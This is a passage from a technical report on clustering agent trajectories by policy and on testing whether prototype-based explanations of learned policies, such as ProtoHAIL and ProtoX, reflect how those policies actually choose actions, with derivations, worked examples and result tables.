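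Time warping shows little advantage in tests on data with known classes. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall, 2022) used 112 datasets to compare nine measures that realign series. With k-means, which represents each cluster by its average, time warping did worse than Euclidean distance. Averaging blurs the features that made the warped series match. All nine measures did better when each cluster was represented by a medoid, which is one of its own series, but time warping was still not significantly better than Euclidean distance. The best measure was move-split-merge, which combines warping with edits to the series.

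Jäger and Wolf simulated pulling a small molecule, biotin, out of a protein in known directions, then checked whether clustering recovered the directions. They scored the match with *normalised mutual information* (NMI):

$$\text{NMI}(C,L) = \frac{2\,I(C,L)}{H(C)+H(L)}$$

C is the clustering, L is the set of true labels, I is the information they share and H is the entropy of each, which measures how varied its labels are. The score is 0 if C and L are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. When the molecule moved at a fixed speed, time warping scored at most 0.61 on two overlapping directions and split one of them into many small clusters. When a spring pulled the molecule, which allowed its speed to vary, the Wasserstein distance scored 0.88 on the same two directions and time warping did worst. Even then the runs moved at similar rates, so warping had little to correct. Jäger and Wolf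 expect it to do better when the timing varies more.

### Distances between embeddings

ProtoHAIL measures distances between embeddings, not raw trajectories. The encoder's training determines which differences between trajectories these distances ignore. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses contrastive learning. The encoder processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and training pulls the two resulting embeddings together while pushing embeddings of different trajectories apart. The method compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on their direction. The training keeps a trajectory's embedding similar despite small disturbances, but the contrastive loss alone does not directly train the encoder to place two different days from the same household close together.

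*On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an embedding for a task closer to identifying policies. The encoder divides a trajectory into skills, then compresses the sequence of skills into one embedding. A decoder is trained to predict each action from the current state and that embedding. Because the decoder already has the state, the embedding is most useful if it describes how this policy's actions differ from those of other policies in the same state.

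Even so, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) point out in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* that an embedding model may identify a policy by the states it visits or its most common actions, without learning how the policy's actions depend on the states. For example, if one household's recordings all come from January and another's from July, an encoder can separate them by temperature alone. Kang and Narasimhan found this problem in a public collection of simulated robot runs, where simple, medium and expert policies often visit separate regions of the state space, so several methods could identify the policies by region.

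To embed a trajectory at test time, Kang and Narasimhan freeze a network that maps states to actions and adjust only a short list of numbers that modifies the network, until it reproduces the trajectory's actions. This list, rather than the output of an ordinary encoder, becomes the embedding. On longer runs of a hopping robot, with tests designed to make shortcuts less useful, a simple classifier could identify every policy from these embeddings, while embeddings from the other methods became less reliable. The advantage did not extend to chess games, and on Formula 1 data the method ranked first but its accuracy was still low. Kang and Narasimhan also note that a model can predict actions accurately while its embeddings fail to separate the policies. A low imitation loss, like the one ProtoHAIL trains for, therefore doesn't guarantee that nearby embeddings come from similar policies.

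### From actions to policies

Common actions are sometimes enough to separate policies. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024) averages the actions over each trajectory:

$$\bar{a}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

Averaging the actions ignores their order and the states. The method uses the averages to find a small group of similar trajectories, then trains a classifier to find the rest of the cluster. Across ten robot tasks, it reached an average adjusted Rand index of 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match to the true policies and 0 is the result expected by chance. Robot policies often have a distinctive way of moving, but households would be harder to cluster because the same thrifty rule gives a high average setting in January and a low one in April. The paper warns that actions alone, without the environment, cannot fully reveal how a policy makes decisions.

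A measure of policy similarity therefore has to compare actions given the states. It can do this by calculating the probability that a policy π would produce a trajectory:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the last product describes how the environment responds. Both are the same for every candidate policy, so they cancel when we compare how well two policies explain a given day, leaving only the probabilities of the actions. Suppose a day has three recorded settings. A thrifty policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and a generous policy gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.36 and 0.05, so the day fits the thrifty policy better.

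This measure ignores the order of the steps, because rearranging the factors leaves the product unchanged. Timing matters only if the state records it and the policy responds to it. A freezing day and a mild day can fit the same policy equally well even if their heater settings have almost nothing in common. But the measure compares a trajectory with a policy, so clustering recordings this way requires finding the policies at the same time.

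### Clustering by policy

*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and Du, 2025) proposes two methods for clustering trajectories by policy. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, which often come from several different policies. Wang, Du and Hu (2026) presented the work under the same title at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026.

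They begin with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and look for the K policies whose combined behaviour best approximates the data. Each trajectory belongs to exactly one cluster, so the problem becomes maximising

$$J(W,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here w_ik is 1 if trajectory i is in cluster k and 0 otherwise, W is the set of these assignments, and θ_k contains the network weights for cluster k. The objective favors clusters in which one policy can account for all the actions.

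*Policy-Guided K-means*, or PG-Kmeans, adapts k-means by using a policy as the centre of each cluster. It first assigns trajectories to clusters at random. It then trains one policy per cluster by behaviour cloning, and moves each trajectory to the cluster whose policy gives its actions the highest probability. It repeats the cloning and reassignment until no trajectory changes cluster.

Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops. Every round that changes the clusters raises J, so no assignment can recur, and there are at most K^N ways to divide N trajectories among K clusters. In their experiments it stopped within 20 rounds. The proof assumes that cloning finds the best policy for each cluster, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee. The algorithm can stop at a poor clustering. On data from a simulated hopping robot, only a quarter of single runs found the right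 clusters. Hu and colleagues therefore run it several times and keep the result with the highest J, which they can calculate without knowing the true labels. They also start with too many clusters and merge some afterwards.

Their second method, the *Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder* (CAAE), uses one network for all the clusters. An encoder compresses each trajectory τ_i into an embedding z_i, and a decoder predicts the actions from z_i and the states. Training minimises

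$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t},z_i) + \alpha\min_k\lVert\mu_k-z_i\rVert^2\Big) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\min\{1,\lVert\mu_j-\mu_k\rVert^2\}$$

The first term makes the embedding useful for predicting actions. The second, with weight α, pulls each embedding towards the nearest of K learned centroids μ_k. The last, like the diversity loss in ProSeNet, pushes the centroids apart only until they are far enough from each other. Without this last term, the encoder could shrink all its embeddings while the decoder scaled them back up. This would lower the second term without changing the predictions, until all the centroids collapsed into one point. On a simulated walking robot, adding the last term raised the NMI from 0.65 to 0.88.

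### How well the clusters match the policies

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. Each of the four D4RL datasets they chose mixes runs from an expert policy and a mediocre one. They also built four small environments, collectively called GridWorld, with three to five policies each. In one of them, Takeball, each policy fetches a different one of four balls before going to the exit.

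The experiments compared the methods with four alternatives. "VAE" compresses trajectories with the same kind of encoder and decoder as CAAE and then applies ordinary k-means. "Return" uses k-means to group trajectories by total reward. DEC learns the embeddings and the clusters at the same time, and SORL is an earlier method that also alternates between fitting policies and assigning trajectories. The table gives average NMI scores.

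| Dataset | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | VAE | Return | DEC | SORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (D4RL) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Ant (D4RL) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d (D4RL) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Hopper (D4RL) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Diagonal (GridWorld) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.10 | – | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Takeball (GridWorld) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.05 | 0.54 |
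| Pathfollowing (GridWorld) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | – | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Extra (GridWorld) | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | – | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary clustering may group trajectories by the structure of the environment or the task instead of by policy. Two trajectories can pass through similar states and still come from policies that select actions differently. The VAE's scores near 0 fit this argument, but they show only that its clusters barely matched the policies, not that the clusters followed the environment. DEC also clusters by distance between embeddings, yet it did well on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

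The D4RL results are less impressive than they look. On HalfCheetah, total reward alone nearly separates the expert from the mediocre policy, and the shortcut that Kang and Narasimhan describe may help as well. PG-Kmeans can be affected by it too, because each cloned network learns only from the states in its own cluster and may give low probabilities to actions in unfamiliar states, even if its policy would have chosen them. Takeball and Diagonal are better tests because their policies all move around the same small grids. Both new methods still scored at least 0.87 on them.

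Both methods failed on Pathfollowing, where the policies disagree only near the start. A single network can imitate all of them with little error, so separating them barely improves the objective. In Extra, two of the three policies follow almost the same route on some maps. CAAE's loss had no clear relation to its NMI on these two datasets, so an analyst without the true labels couldn't use the loss to choose the best run.

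### When several clusterings are right

Better training cannot remove every error, because several clusterings may fit the data equally well. Hu and colleagues show this with a graph in which each trajectory is a point, and a line joins two trajectories if they take different actions in the same state. They assume that each policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, so joined trajectories must come from different policies. Dividing the trajectories among K policies then amounts to colouring the points with K colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

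Any graph can also be translated into a set of trajectories by taking each line in turn, choosing a state that neither of its two trajectories has used yet, and giving them different actions there. Policy clustering is therefore at least as hard as graph colouring. Colouring a general graph with three colours is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems.

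For explanations, ambiguity matters more than computing time. Take three recordings from the heated house:

- **A:** At six in the morning, with the room at 16 degrees, the heater goes to full power.
- **B:** In exactly the same state, the heater stays off.
- **C:** On a July evening, with the room at 26 degrees, the heater stays off.

A and B conflict, so they need different policies. C shares no state with either, so with two clusters it can join A or B equally well. Either way, some deterministic policy fits each cluster perfectly, so every action has probability 1 and J reaches its maximum of 0. The heater is off in both B and C, but this doesn't show that they share a policy, because a household that heats at 16 degrees would also leave the heater off at 26. A neural network trained on these recordings would still assign C to one of the clusters, depending on the network's random starting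 weights and how it generalises from cold rooms to warm ones.

If the program groups C with A and shows A as the prototype trajectory, people may conclude that C's household turns the heater to full at 16 degrees, even though no recording shows what the household does at that temperature.

A fourth recording, D, could determine which cluster C joins. Suppose D agrees with A in the cold room but has the heater on in C's July state. D then conflicts with both B and C, so the only valid clusters are A with D and B with C. If D instead had the heater off in July, as C does, C could still join either cluster, because the colouring rule counts only conflicts, not agreements.

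In these examples only C's place is in doubt, but sometimes the policies themselves are. Hu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. In the heated house, the states could be a cold morning and a cold evening. Each recording contains one step, and the data include both states with the heater on and off. The recordings could come from one household that always heats and another that never does, or from one that heats only in the morning and another that heats only in the evening. Either pair would produce the same four kinds of recording. If mornings and evenings are equally common, knowing a recording's cluster under one account doesn't help predict its cluster under the other.

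Hu and colleagues reply that realistic data can still give stable and meaningful clusters, and their high scores on six of the eight datasets support this. But they also report in their appendix that ambiguous policies often turn up in practical datasets. In an earlier version of Takeball, the four numbered balls swapped places at random among four fixed positions, and each expert always fetched the ball with its own number. The clustering almost always found four other policies, each of which went to a fixed position whatever ball was there. Those policies produce the same overall set of trajectories and are easier for a network to learn. The program recovered the experts' policies only when its starting clusters were close to them, with an NMI above 0.6. So even clusters that come out the same in every run may not be the experts' policies.

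### What counts as the same state

All these conflicts depend on what the state includes. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, but only one receives a drug. Their doctors may be following the same policy and continuing the treatment each patient had already started. In that case, their decisions appear to conflict only because the state omits the previous treatment.

*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such details matter for predicting doctors' decisions. The decisions involved choosing drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, ordering brain scans for suspected Alzheimer's disease, and intensive care for sepsis and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The datasets ranged from 1,605 to 20,932 patients. Some models received short handmade summaries, such as the current measurements,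 the last treatment, or totals over the patient's past. Others took the full history as input and learned their own summary.

The table gives AUC scores in per cent, where guessing scores 50. The first four rows use logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight.

| Information about the patient | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 56.2 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
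| Previous treatment | 53.9 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Both | 56.8 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 94.0 |
| Both, plus totals over the past | 65.3 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Full history, ProSeNet | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Full history, ordinary recurrent network | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

With a few facts about the past as input, the simple model performs nearly as well as the networks given the full history. ProSeNet, which uses prototypes, also scores within 1.3 points of the ordinary recurrent network on every task.

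In arthritis, the previous treatment predicts the next one far better than the current measurements do, probably because doctors often continue a treatment. But an average score can hide poor predictions of the decisions that matter most. In sepsis, the previous treatment was a poor predictor early in a patient's stay and a good one later. Relying on it alone also reduced accuracy most for patients whose condition was changing quickly. Clustering based only on the previous treatment could group patients by the treatment they were already on and miss how doctors respond when a patient gets worse.

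Adding more history makes the clusters less informative, even when it improves predictions. If the state contains a patient's whole record, two patients almost never share a state, so the graph has almost no lines and nearly any clustering is valid. The same is true of detailed measurements such as a robot's joint angles, which rarely repeat exactly. A neural network can still cluster these trajectories by treating similar states as the same, but then the clusters depend on which states it treats as similar.

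## Does the policy really decide by its nearest prototype?

Even if the clusters are sound, the policy may not use them to choose its actions. ProtoHAIL's formula computes each action from a weighted sum of the squared distances to all the prototypes, with no step that picks the closest one. Yet Wang and colleagues define their method as one in which the closest prototype trajectories both produce and explain each new action.

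### Many prototypes, one point

Wang and colleagues rewrite this sum as a quadratic function of the embedding. For one prototype vector p_k with weight b_k, and the current history's embedding h, the term is

$$-b_k\lVert h-p_k\rVert^2 = -b_k\,h^\top h + 2b_k\,p_k^\top h - b_k\,p_k^\top p_k$$

The first term on the right depends on the squared length of h, the second is linear in h, and the third is constant. The paper concludes that the relationship between the embedding and the action has at most two pieces, each steadily rising or falling, and that this makes the policy easier to interpret.

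The next step is this report's own derivation. Let B be the sum of all the weights b_k. If B is not zero, adding up the K terms and completing the square gives

$$\sum_k b_k\lVert h-p_k\rVert^2 = B\lVert h-c\rVert^2 + V, \qquad c=\frac{1}{B}\sum_k b_k\,p_k, \qquad V=\sum_k b_k\lVert p_k-c\rVert^2$$

Neither c nor V depends on the current history, so the action depends on the history only through its distance from one point, c, the weighted average of the prototype vectors. This point need not be a prototype, and there may be no real trajectory near it.

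Take three prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Linear layers usually also add a constant, the bias, which is 3 here. (Without a bias, positive weights could never produce an action above 0.5.) The weights add up to 0.2, c is (1, 2) and V is 1.4, so the policy is

$$a = \sigma\big(3 - 0.05\,d_1^2 - 0.05\,d_2^2 - 0.10\,d_3^2\big) = \sigma\big(1.6 - 0.2\,\lVert h-(1,2)\rVert^2\big)$$

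where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three prototypes.

| Embedding | Nearest prototype | Squared distances to the prototypes | Squared distance to c | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 16, 0, 32 | 13 | 0.27 |
| (−2, 4) | (0, 4) | 20, 52, 4 | 13 | 0.27 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 16, 32, 0 | 5 | 0.65 |

The first two embeddings have different nearest prototypes but get the same action. The last two share a nearest prototype, yet a virtual machine that requested 16 cores would get about 4 in one case and 10 in the other. The highest action, 0.83, occurs at c, which is equally far from two of the prototypes.

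Different prototypes can also give the same policy. With a bias of 2.4, two prototypes at (−1, 2) and (3, 2), each with a weight of 0.10, produce the same action as the original three for every embedding. An engineer could show people either set, and nobody could tell from the policy's actions which set the network had stored.

If some weights are negative, c can lie far from all the prototypes. The earlier example of ProtoHAIL's formula had prototypes at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 3) with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, which puts c at (−0.5, −2.5). If B is negative, the action rises with distance from c. If B is exactly zero, the squared lengths cancel and there is no central point. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a prototype at (4, 0) and −0.1 on one at (0, 0) gives a score of 0.8x − 1.6, where x is the first coordinate of the embedding. The action then keeps rising as x increases, even past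 the prototype at (4, 0).

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of this mismatch in image classification. A network that applies a linear layer to squared distances learned to separate handwritten zeros from other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One of its four prototypes clearly looks like a 0, but its weights favour the class "other" by 66% to 34%. Yet the twelve test images closest to this prototype are all zeros, and the network classifies them all correctly. This is possible because, as the derivation shows, the difference between the two classes' scores again depends on the distance to one point, or on one direction, so the weights on a single prototype don't determine how the network classifies images near it.

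### How much the encoder can restore

A defender of ProtoHAIL could reply that training shapes the encoder around the prototypes. The representation loss pulls each trajectory towards a prototype vector, and if the clusters are tight enough, every history in a cluster gets nearly the same action as its prototype vector. The nearest prototype would then predict the action well, even though the formula depends on c. In the example above, all embeddings within 0.5 of (0, 4) get actions between 0.53 and 0.73.

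ProtoHAIL's clusters can't be very tight at every step, because each prototype vector stands for a whole trajectory while the action has to change from hour to hour. If the embedding of every history exactly matched one of the cloud policy's three prototypes, the policy could choose only three ratios. An email service might need a ratio of 0.2 at night and 0.7 at midday, so its embedding has to move during the day, and that movement determines each hour's ratio. People could use the nearest prototype to identify the kind of service, but it wouldn't explain the ratio at a given hour.

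The encoder can also adapt to prototypes that carry no information. In another experiment in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, the prototype vectors had random values that stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned to classify digits. The network was about as accurate as one with learned prototypes, and its decoder turned the random vectors into sharp images of digits. A convincing prototype image is therefore weak evidence that the vector captured a class already present in the data.

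The same algebra is less of a problem in Prototypical Networks, the image classifier that Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017. It computes the squared distance from an image's embedding to each class's prototype, which is the average embedding of that class, then converts the negative distances into probabilities. The squared length of the image's embedding is the same in every class's score, so it cancels, leaving a linear classifier. But the most probable class is still always the one with the nearest prototype. In ProtoHAIL, all the distances contribute to a single output, so the nearest prototype doesn't necessarily determine that output.

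Snell and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier is enough because the encoder can learn any nonlinearity the task needs. ProtoHAIL's encoder can likewise place each history at whatever distance from c gives the right action, so using a single point need not reduce accuracy. But then most of the decision happens in the encoder, which people can't interpret.

### Similarities that fade with distance

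The collapse to one point happens because ProtoHAIL adds up squared distances. Other similarity functions avoid it. ProSeNet and the sepsis systems use an exponential similarity, e to the power of −d². PW-Net, which adds prototypes to an already trained policy, uses a logarithmic one:

$$\ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the value finite when d is zero. The table uses an ε of 0.0001.

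| Squared distance | ProtoHAIL | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| 16 | −16 | 0.0000001 | 0.06 |

In ProtoHAIL, a distant prototype contributes a larger number than a near one with the same weight. With the other two functions, a prototype's contribution shrinks as its distance from the history grows, so each prototype mainly affects the histories near it, and no single point can replace them all.

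Exponential similarity creates a different problem for a history that is far from every prototype. All its similarities are close to zero, so the bias alone sets the action and no prototype explains it. Interpretable Skill Learning, the sepsis method from Jiang and colleagues, rescales the similarities to add up to 1. In the example, this would give the prototype at (0, 4) more than 99.99% of the weight for the embedding (−2, 4), although their raw similarity is only 0.018. A prototype can get a large share just because the others match even worse, so people would need to see both the share and the raw similarity.

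Matsson and Johansson keep only the few highest similarities because a doctor may find a decision hard to follow if the patient closely resembles more than ten prototypes. They can set the rest to zero because zero means no similarity on the exponential scale. On ProtoHAIL's scale, zero means a perfect match, so under the same rule the history would count as identical to every discarded prototype.

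### What the sepsis experiments show

Jiang and colleagues tested Interpretable Skill Learning by retraining it with parts removed. The clustering loss keeps patients' segments near prototype vectors, the evidence loss keeps each prototype vector near a real segment, and the diversity loss keeps the vectors apart.

| Version | Jaccard | AUC (pooled) | AUC (averaged over classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
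| Complete method | 0.5487 | 0.8048 | 0.7837 |
| No prototype layer | 0.5497 | 0.8092 | 0.7875 |
| No clustering loss | 0.5341 | 0.7969 | 0.7774 |
| No evidence loss | 0.4870 | 0.7643 | 0.7605 |
| No diversity loss | 0.5409 | 0.7992 | 0.7767 |

The method doesn't owe its accuracy to prototypes, but the large drop without the evidence loss suggests that the complete policy does use them. That loss limits how far the prototype vectors move when the program projects them after training. If the policy had ignored the mixture of prototypes it receives, moving them would have done no harm.

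The policy doesn't depend on a single prototype. On the test patients, the five highest-weighted of the 25 prototypes received 64.51% of the total weight on average. A doctor who looked only at the nearest prototype would therefore miss at least 35% of the weight on average, and probably much more.

The diversity loss allows this overlap because it stops pushing two prototype vectors apart once their squared distance reaches 1. At that distance, a segment lying exactly on one vector still has a similarity of 0.37 to the other. If four other prototypes were that close, the matching prototype would get only 40% of the weight, even for a segment identical to its own example.

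The policy also receives the patient's current state directly, including past treatment, which strongly predicts the next treatment in the sepsis data that Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues studied. Behaviour cloning uses only the current state and reaches 95% of the complete method's Jaccard score. The policy could therefore choose many doses by continuing the previous treatment rather than by using the five similar patients that the screen shows a doctor.

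Jiang and colleagues examined two patients' trajectories and found that the policy's doses agreed with the average dose in the five highest-weighted prototypes. But they chose trajectories on which the policy had imitated the doctors well. Agreement alone also wouldn't show which input determined the dose, because a patient's current state and the most similar segments often point to the same treatment.

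### Do robot policies look up demonstrations?

Some policies without a prototype layer may still act by recalling examples. The evidence comes mainly from *diffusion policies*, which control robots. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and repeatedly removes noise, using camera images and other observations at each step, until a short sequence of actions remains.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that such a policy memorises its training actions and works like a lookup table. They trained a robot arm to grasp a cup with 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position, and then compared its movements with the demonstrations using the score

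$$S = 1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}$$

Here s is the average distance between matched points on two action sequences, τ^(r) is the robot's sequence, and τ^(1) and τ^(2) are the closest and second-closest training sequences. Exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two training sequences scores 0.5.

The scores were close to 1 for the familiar cup positions. When He and colleagues put the cup between those positions, the robot closely followed one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. Even when they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the robot's actions stayed very close to a training sequence.

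A policy can copy a training example without copying the nearest one. With unfamiliar images, the policy tended to fall back on one or two default sequences. In two of seven altered scenes, it followed the wrong training sequence for the cup's position. In those cases, the closest demonstration would have been the wrong explanation, even though the robot was copying a demonstration.

He et al. also built a lookup policy called ALT. Its encoder converts the camera images and the arm's position into an embedding, which ALT uses to find the most similar stored moment and replay the actions that followed it. If nothing stored is similar enough, ALT flags the situation as unfamiliar. In familiar scenes, ALT and the diffusion policy both completed every grasp, but ALT chose its actions in 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. A simpler lookup that compared raw pixels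 completed 63.3% of grasps. The nearest stored moment does explain ALT's actions, although the encoder determines which moment is nearest.

The experiment covered one simple task with few demonstrations, and harder tasks give a different result. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour policy on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. The policy averages the actions from the five most similar training states, giving closer ones more weight. Its best success rate was 12%, while flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, averaged between 58% and 76% with three network designs.

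Pan and colleagues accept that lookup may be enough for easy tasks such as picking up a can. Their result doesn't rule out every kind of lookup on Tool-Hang, because averaging five neighbours can blur a precise movement, and a search in a well-trained embedding might find better matches, as ALT's advantage over pixel matching suggests.

They found another sign that the policies don't pick randomly among several memorised movements. For each observation, they averaged the actions that a flow policy produced from 64 random starting points. Success on Tool-Hang was 76% with the averaged actions and 80% with ordinary sampling, and the drops on two other tasks were similarly small. The averaged actions should have been useless if the starting point selected one of several quite different movements. The policy could still be retrieving one particular memory for each observation.

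The length of training matters too. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated threading task. They then gave both policies the same unfamiliar observations and starting noise. As training continued, the policies' actions first became more alike and then diverged, which suggests that each was increasingly fitting its own demonstrations. Each policy's actions also moved closer to its own training set, relative to how far new expert actions were from that set.

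Sun and colleagues found in related experiments that longer training could raise the average success rate while reducing the chance of ever succeeding from the hardest starting positions. A nearest-prototype explanation could therefore fit a policy better late in training than early on, so engineers should test the explanation on the version they deploy.

A few prototypes may not explain even a true lookup policy. If the cup-grasping robot copies one of 30 demonstrations, a display of only three leaves out most of the movements it can copy.

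### Testing the claim

One way to test whether a policy uses a prototype is to delete the prototype and see how the action changes. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports a similar test on a language model. Disrupting a prototype linked to female or male words changed the probability of the model's next word, while disrupting an unrelated prototype had almost no effect. The unrelated prototype is needed as a control because damaging any part of a network might change its output.

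Deletion is easy when zero similarity means no match. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), for instance, describes a model that lets people remove a prototype's whole probability of being selected, which amounts to telling the model that the input is not similar to it at all. In ProtoHAIL, deletion gives misleading results. Starting from the embedding (−2, 4) in the three-prototype example, deleting one prototype at a time changes the action as follows:

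| Deleted prototype | Squared distance | Action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 |
| (0, 4), the nearest | 4 | 0.35 |
| (0, 0) | 20 | 0.50 |
| (4, 0), the farthest | 52 | 0.83 |

The nearest prototype appears to matter least, even though it has the largest weight. This is partly because deleting a term has the same effect as setting its distance to zero, a perfect match. A fairer test would replace each distance with its average over many histories and measure how much the action changes.

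Swapping part of an input can reveal effects that deleting it misses. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. Removing one part changed the predicted species in only 2% of cases, but replacing it with the same part of a bird from the second most likely species changed the prediction to that species in 14%. When the swaps started with the part that contributed most to the decision, one swap was enough for 37 of the 60 birds. Deleting a part may have little effect because the remaining parts still support the original answer, whereas a swap adds evidence for another answer.

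These swaps had predictable effects because the classifier encodes each part separately. When a second version of the network encoded every part in the context of the whole image, the swapped part still favoured the original species in 86% of edits. An engineer could run the same test on a policy by replacing the last few hours of a service's history with hours from a service in another cluster. But ProtoHAIL's encoder processes the whole history together, so the effect of a swap may be just as hard to predict from the prototypes.

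A direct test of Wang and colleagues' claim would compare the policy's action at each step with the nearest prototype's action. But each ProtoHAIL prototype shows a whole trajectory with a different ratio for every hour, and the method doesn't specify which hour corresponds to the present one. An engineer could use the ratio recorded at the same hour of the day, or the ratio that the policy computes at the prototype vector. Matsson and Johansson avoid this choice because each of their prototypes ends just before a treatment decision, so they can run the model on that patient's history and list the probability of each treatment.

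The comparison also needs a baseline. In the three-prototype example, the policy's actions at the prototypes are 0.65, 0.27 and 0.65. Predicting the actions for the three embeddings in the first table from their nearest prototypes gives two correct answers and one error of 0.38. Always guessing 0.27 does equally well. If a service's CPU usage barely changes, almost any prototype will seem to explain the policy, so the comparison should require the nearest prototype to predict actions better than both a constant guess and a randomly chosen prototype.

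The remaining test measures the projection gap, the distance between a prototype vector and the embedding of the real trajectory that people see. That distance is hard to interpret by itself, so engineers should also replace the vector with the real embedding and record how the actions change. Suppose the real trajectory nearest to the prototype at (0, 4) has its embedding at (0, 3.5). The replacement barely changes the action at (0, 4), from 0.65 to 0.64, but raises the action at (4, 0), far from the moved prototype, from 0.27 to 0.35. Checking only the histories closest to each prototype would miss the larger change.

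Wang and colleagues report none of these tests for ProtoHAIL. Their cloud results show that the policy performs well in a simulator, but a policy that depends on one hidden point could perform equally well.

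## What can prototypes show about a policy that is already trained?

ProtoHAIL and the sepsis systems had prototypes from the start of training. An engineer who does not want to retrain a working policy has to look for prototypes afterwards. What people can learn from these prototypes depends on what the method clusters. Some methods cluster single states, so their prototypes are moments from a game or a drive. Others cluster stretches of behaviour from either the policy's own runs or the data it learned from.

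### A copy with prototypes

Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, train a second network, ProtoX, to imitate the trained agent without changing the agent. The second network has a prototype layer, and its prototypes serve as the explanation of the agent. ProtoX needs only a recording of the agent's states and actions, so it works even if nobody can inspect the agent's own network. The recording contains 30,000 state-action pairs per game, and each state is the last few frames of the video game.

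Similarity is difficult to define in a game. Two frames of Super Mario can look almost identical although the agent runs in one and jumps in the next. A hole and a pipe look different, but both require a jump. ProtoX deals with this in four steps:

1. An encoder learns which states look alike. For each state, the program picks a nearby moment with the same action, a nearby moment with a different action, and a moment from another part of the game. Training pulls the state towards the moment with the same action and away from the nearby one with a different action. It also pushes the two mismatched moments apart. Ragodos and colleagues then freeze the encoder.
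2. A linear layer A lets states with the same action move closer together. A penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖² keeps the layer close to a rotation, which would leave all distances unchanged, so it can adjust the encoder's distances only slightly. After this step, the states nearest to a jump over a hole include jumps over a green pipe.
3. The network compares the result with several prototype vectors for each action. The similarity is e to the power of −0.05 times the distance. A linear layer turns the similarities into a score for each action, and the highest score wins.
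4. Every 25 passes through the data, the program projects each prototype vector onto the nearest real state. After training, it merges the duplicates, which reduced 350 prototypes to 17 on one Mario level.

The table shows how often, in per cent, ProtoX and an ordinary network that imitates the same agent chose the agent's action. A *flip point* is a point where the agent's action differs from its previous one.

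| Game | ProtoX, all states | Ordinary network, all states | ProtoX, flip points | Ordinary network, flip points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95 | 95 | 84 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 96 | 98 | 87 | 99 |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 93 | 99 | 94 | 97 |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 95 | 99 | 89 | 99 |

In three of the four games, ProtoX is clearly less accurate at flip points than overall. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it misses 13% of them, while the ordinary network misses 1%. Flip points are often the moments people most want explained, because the action changes even though the picture barely does.

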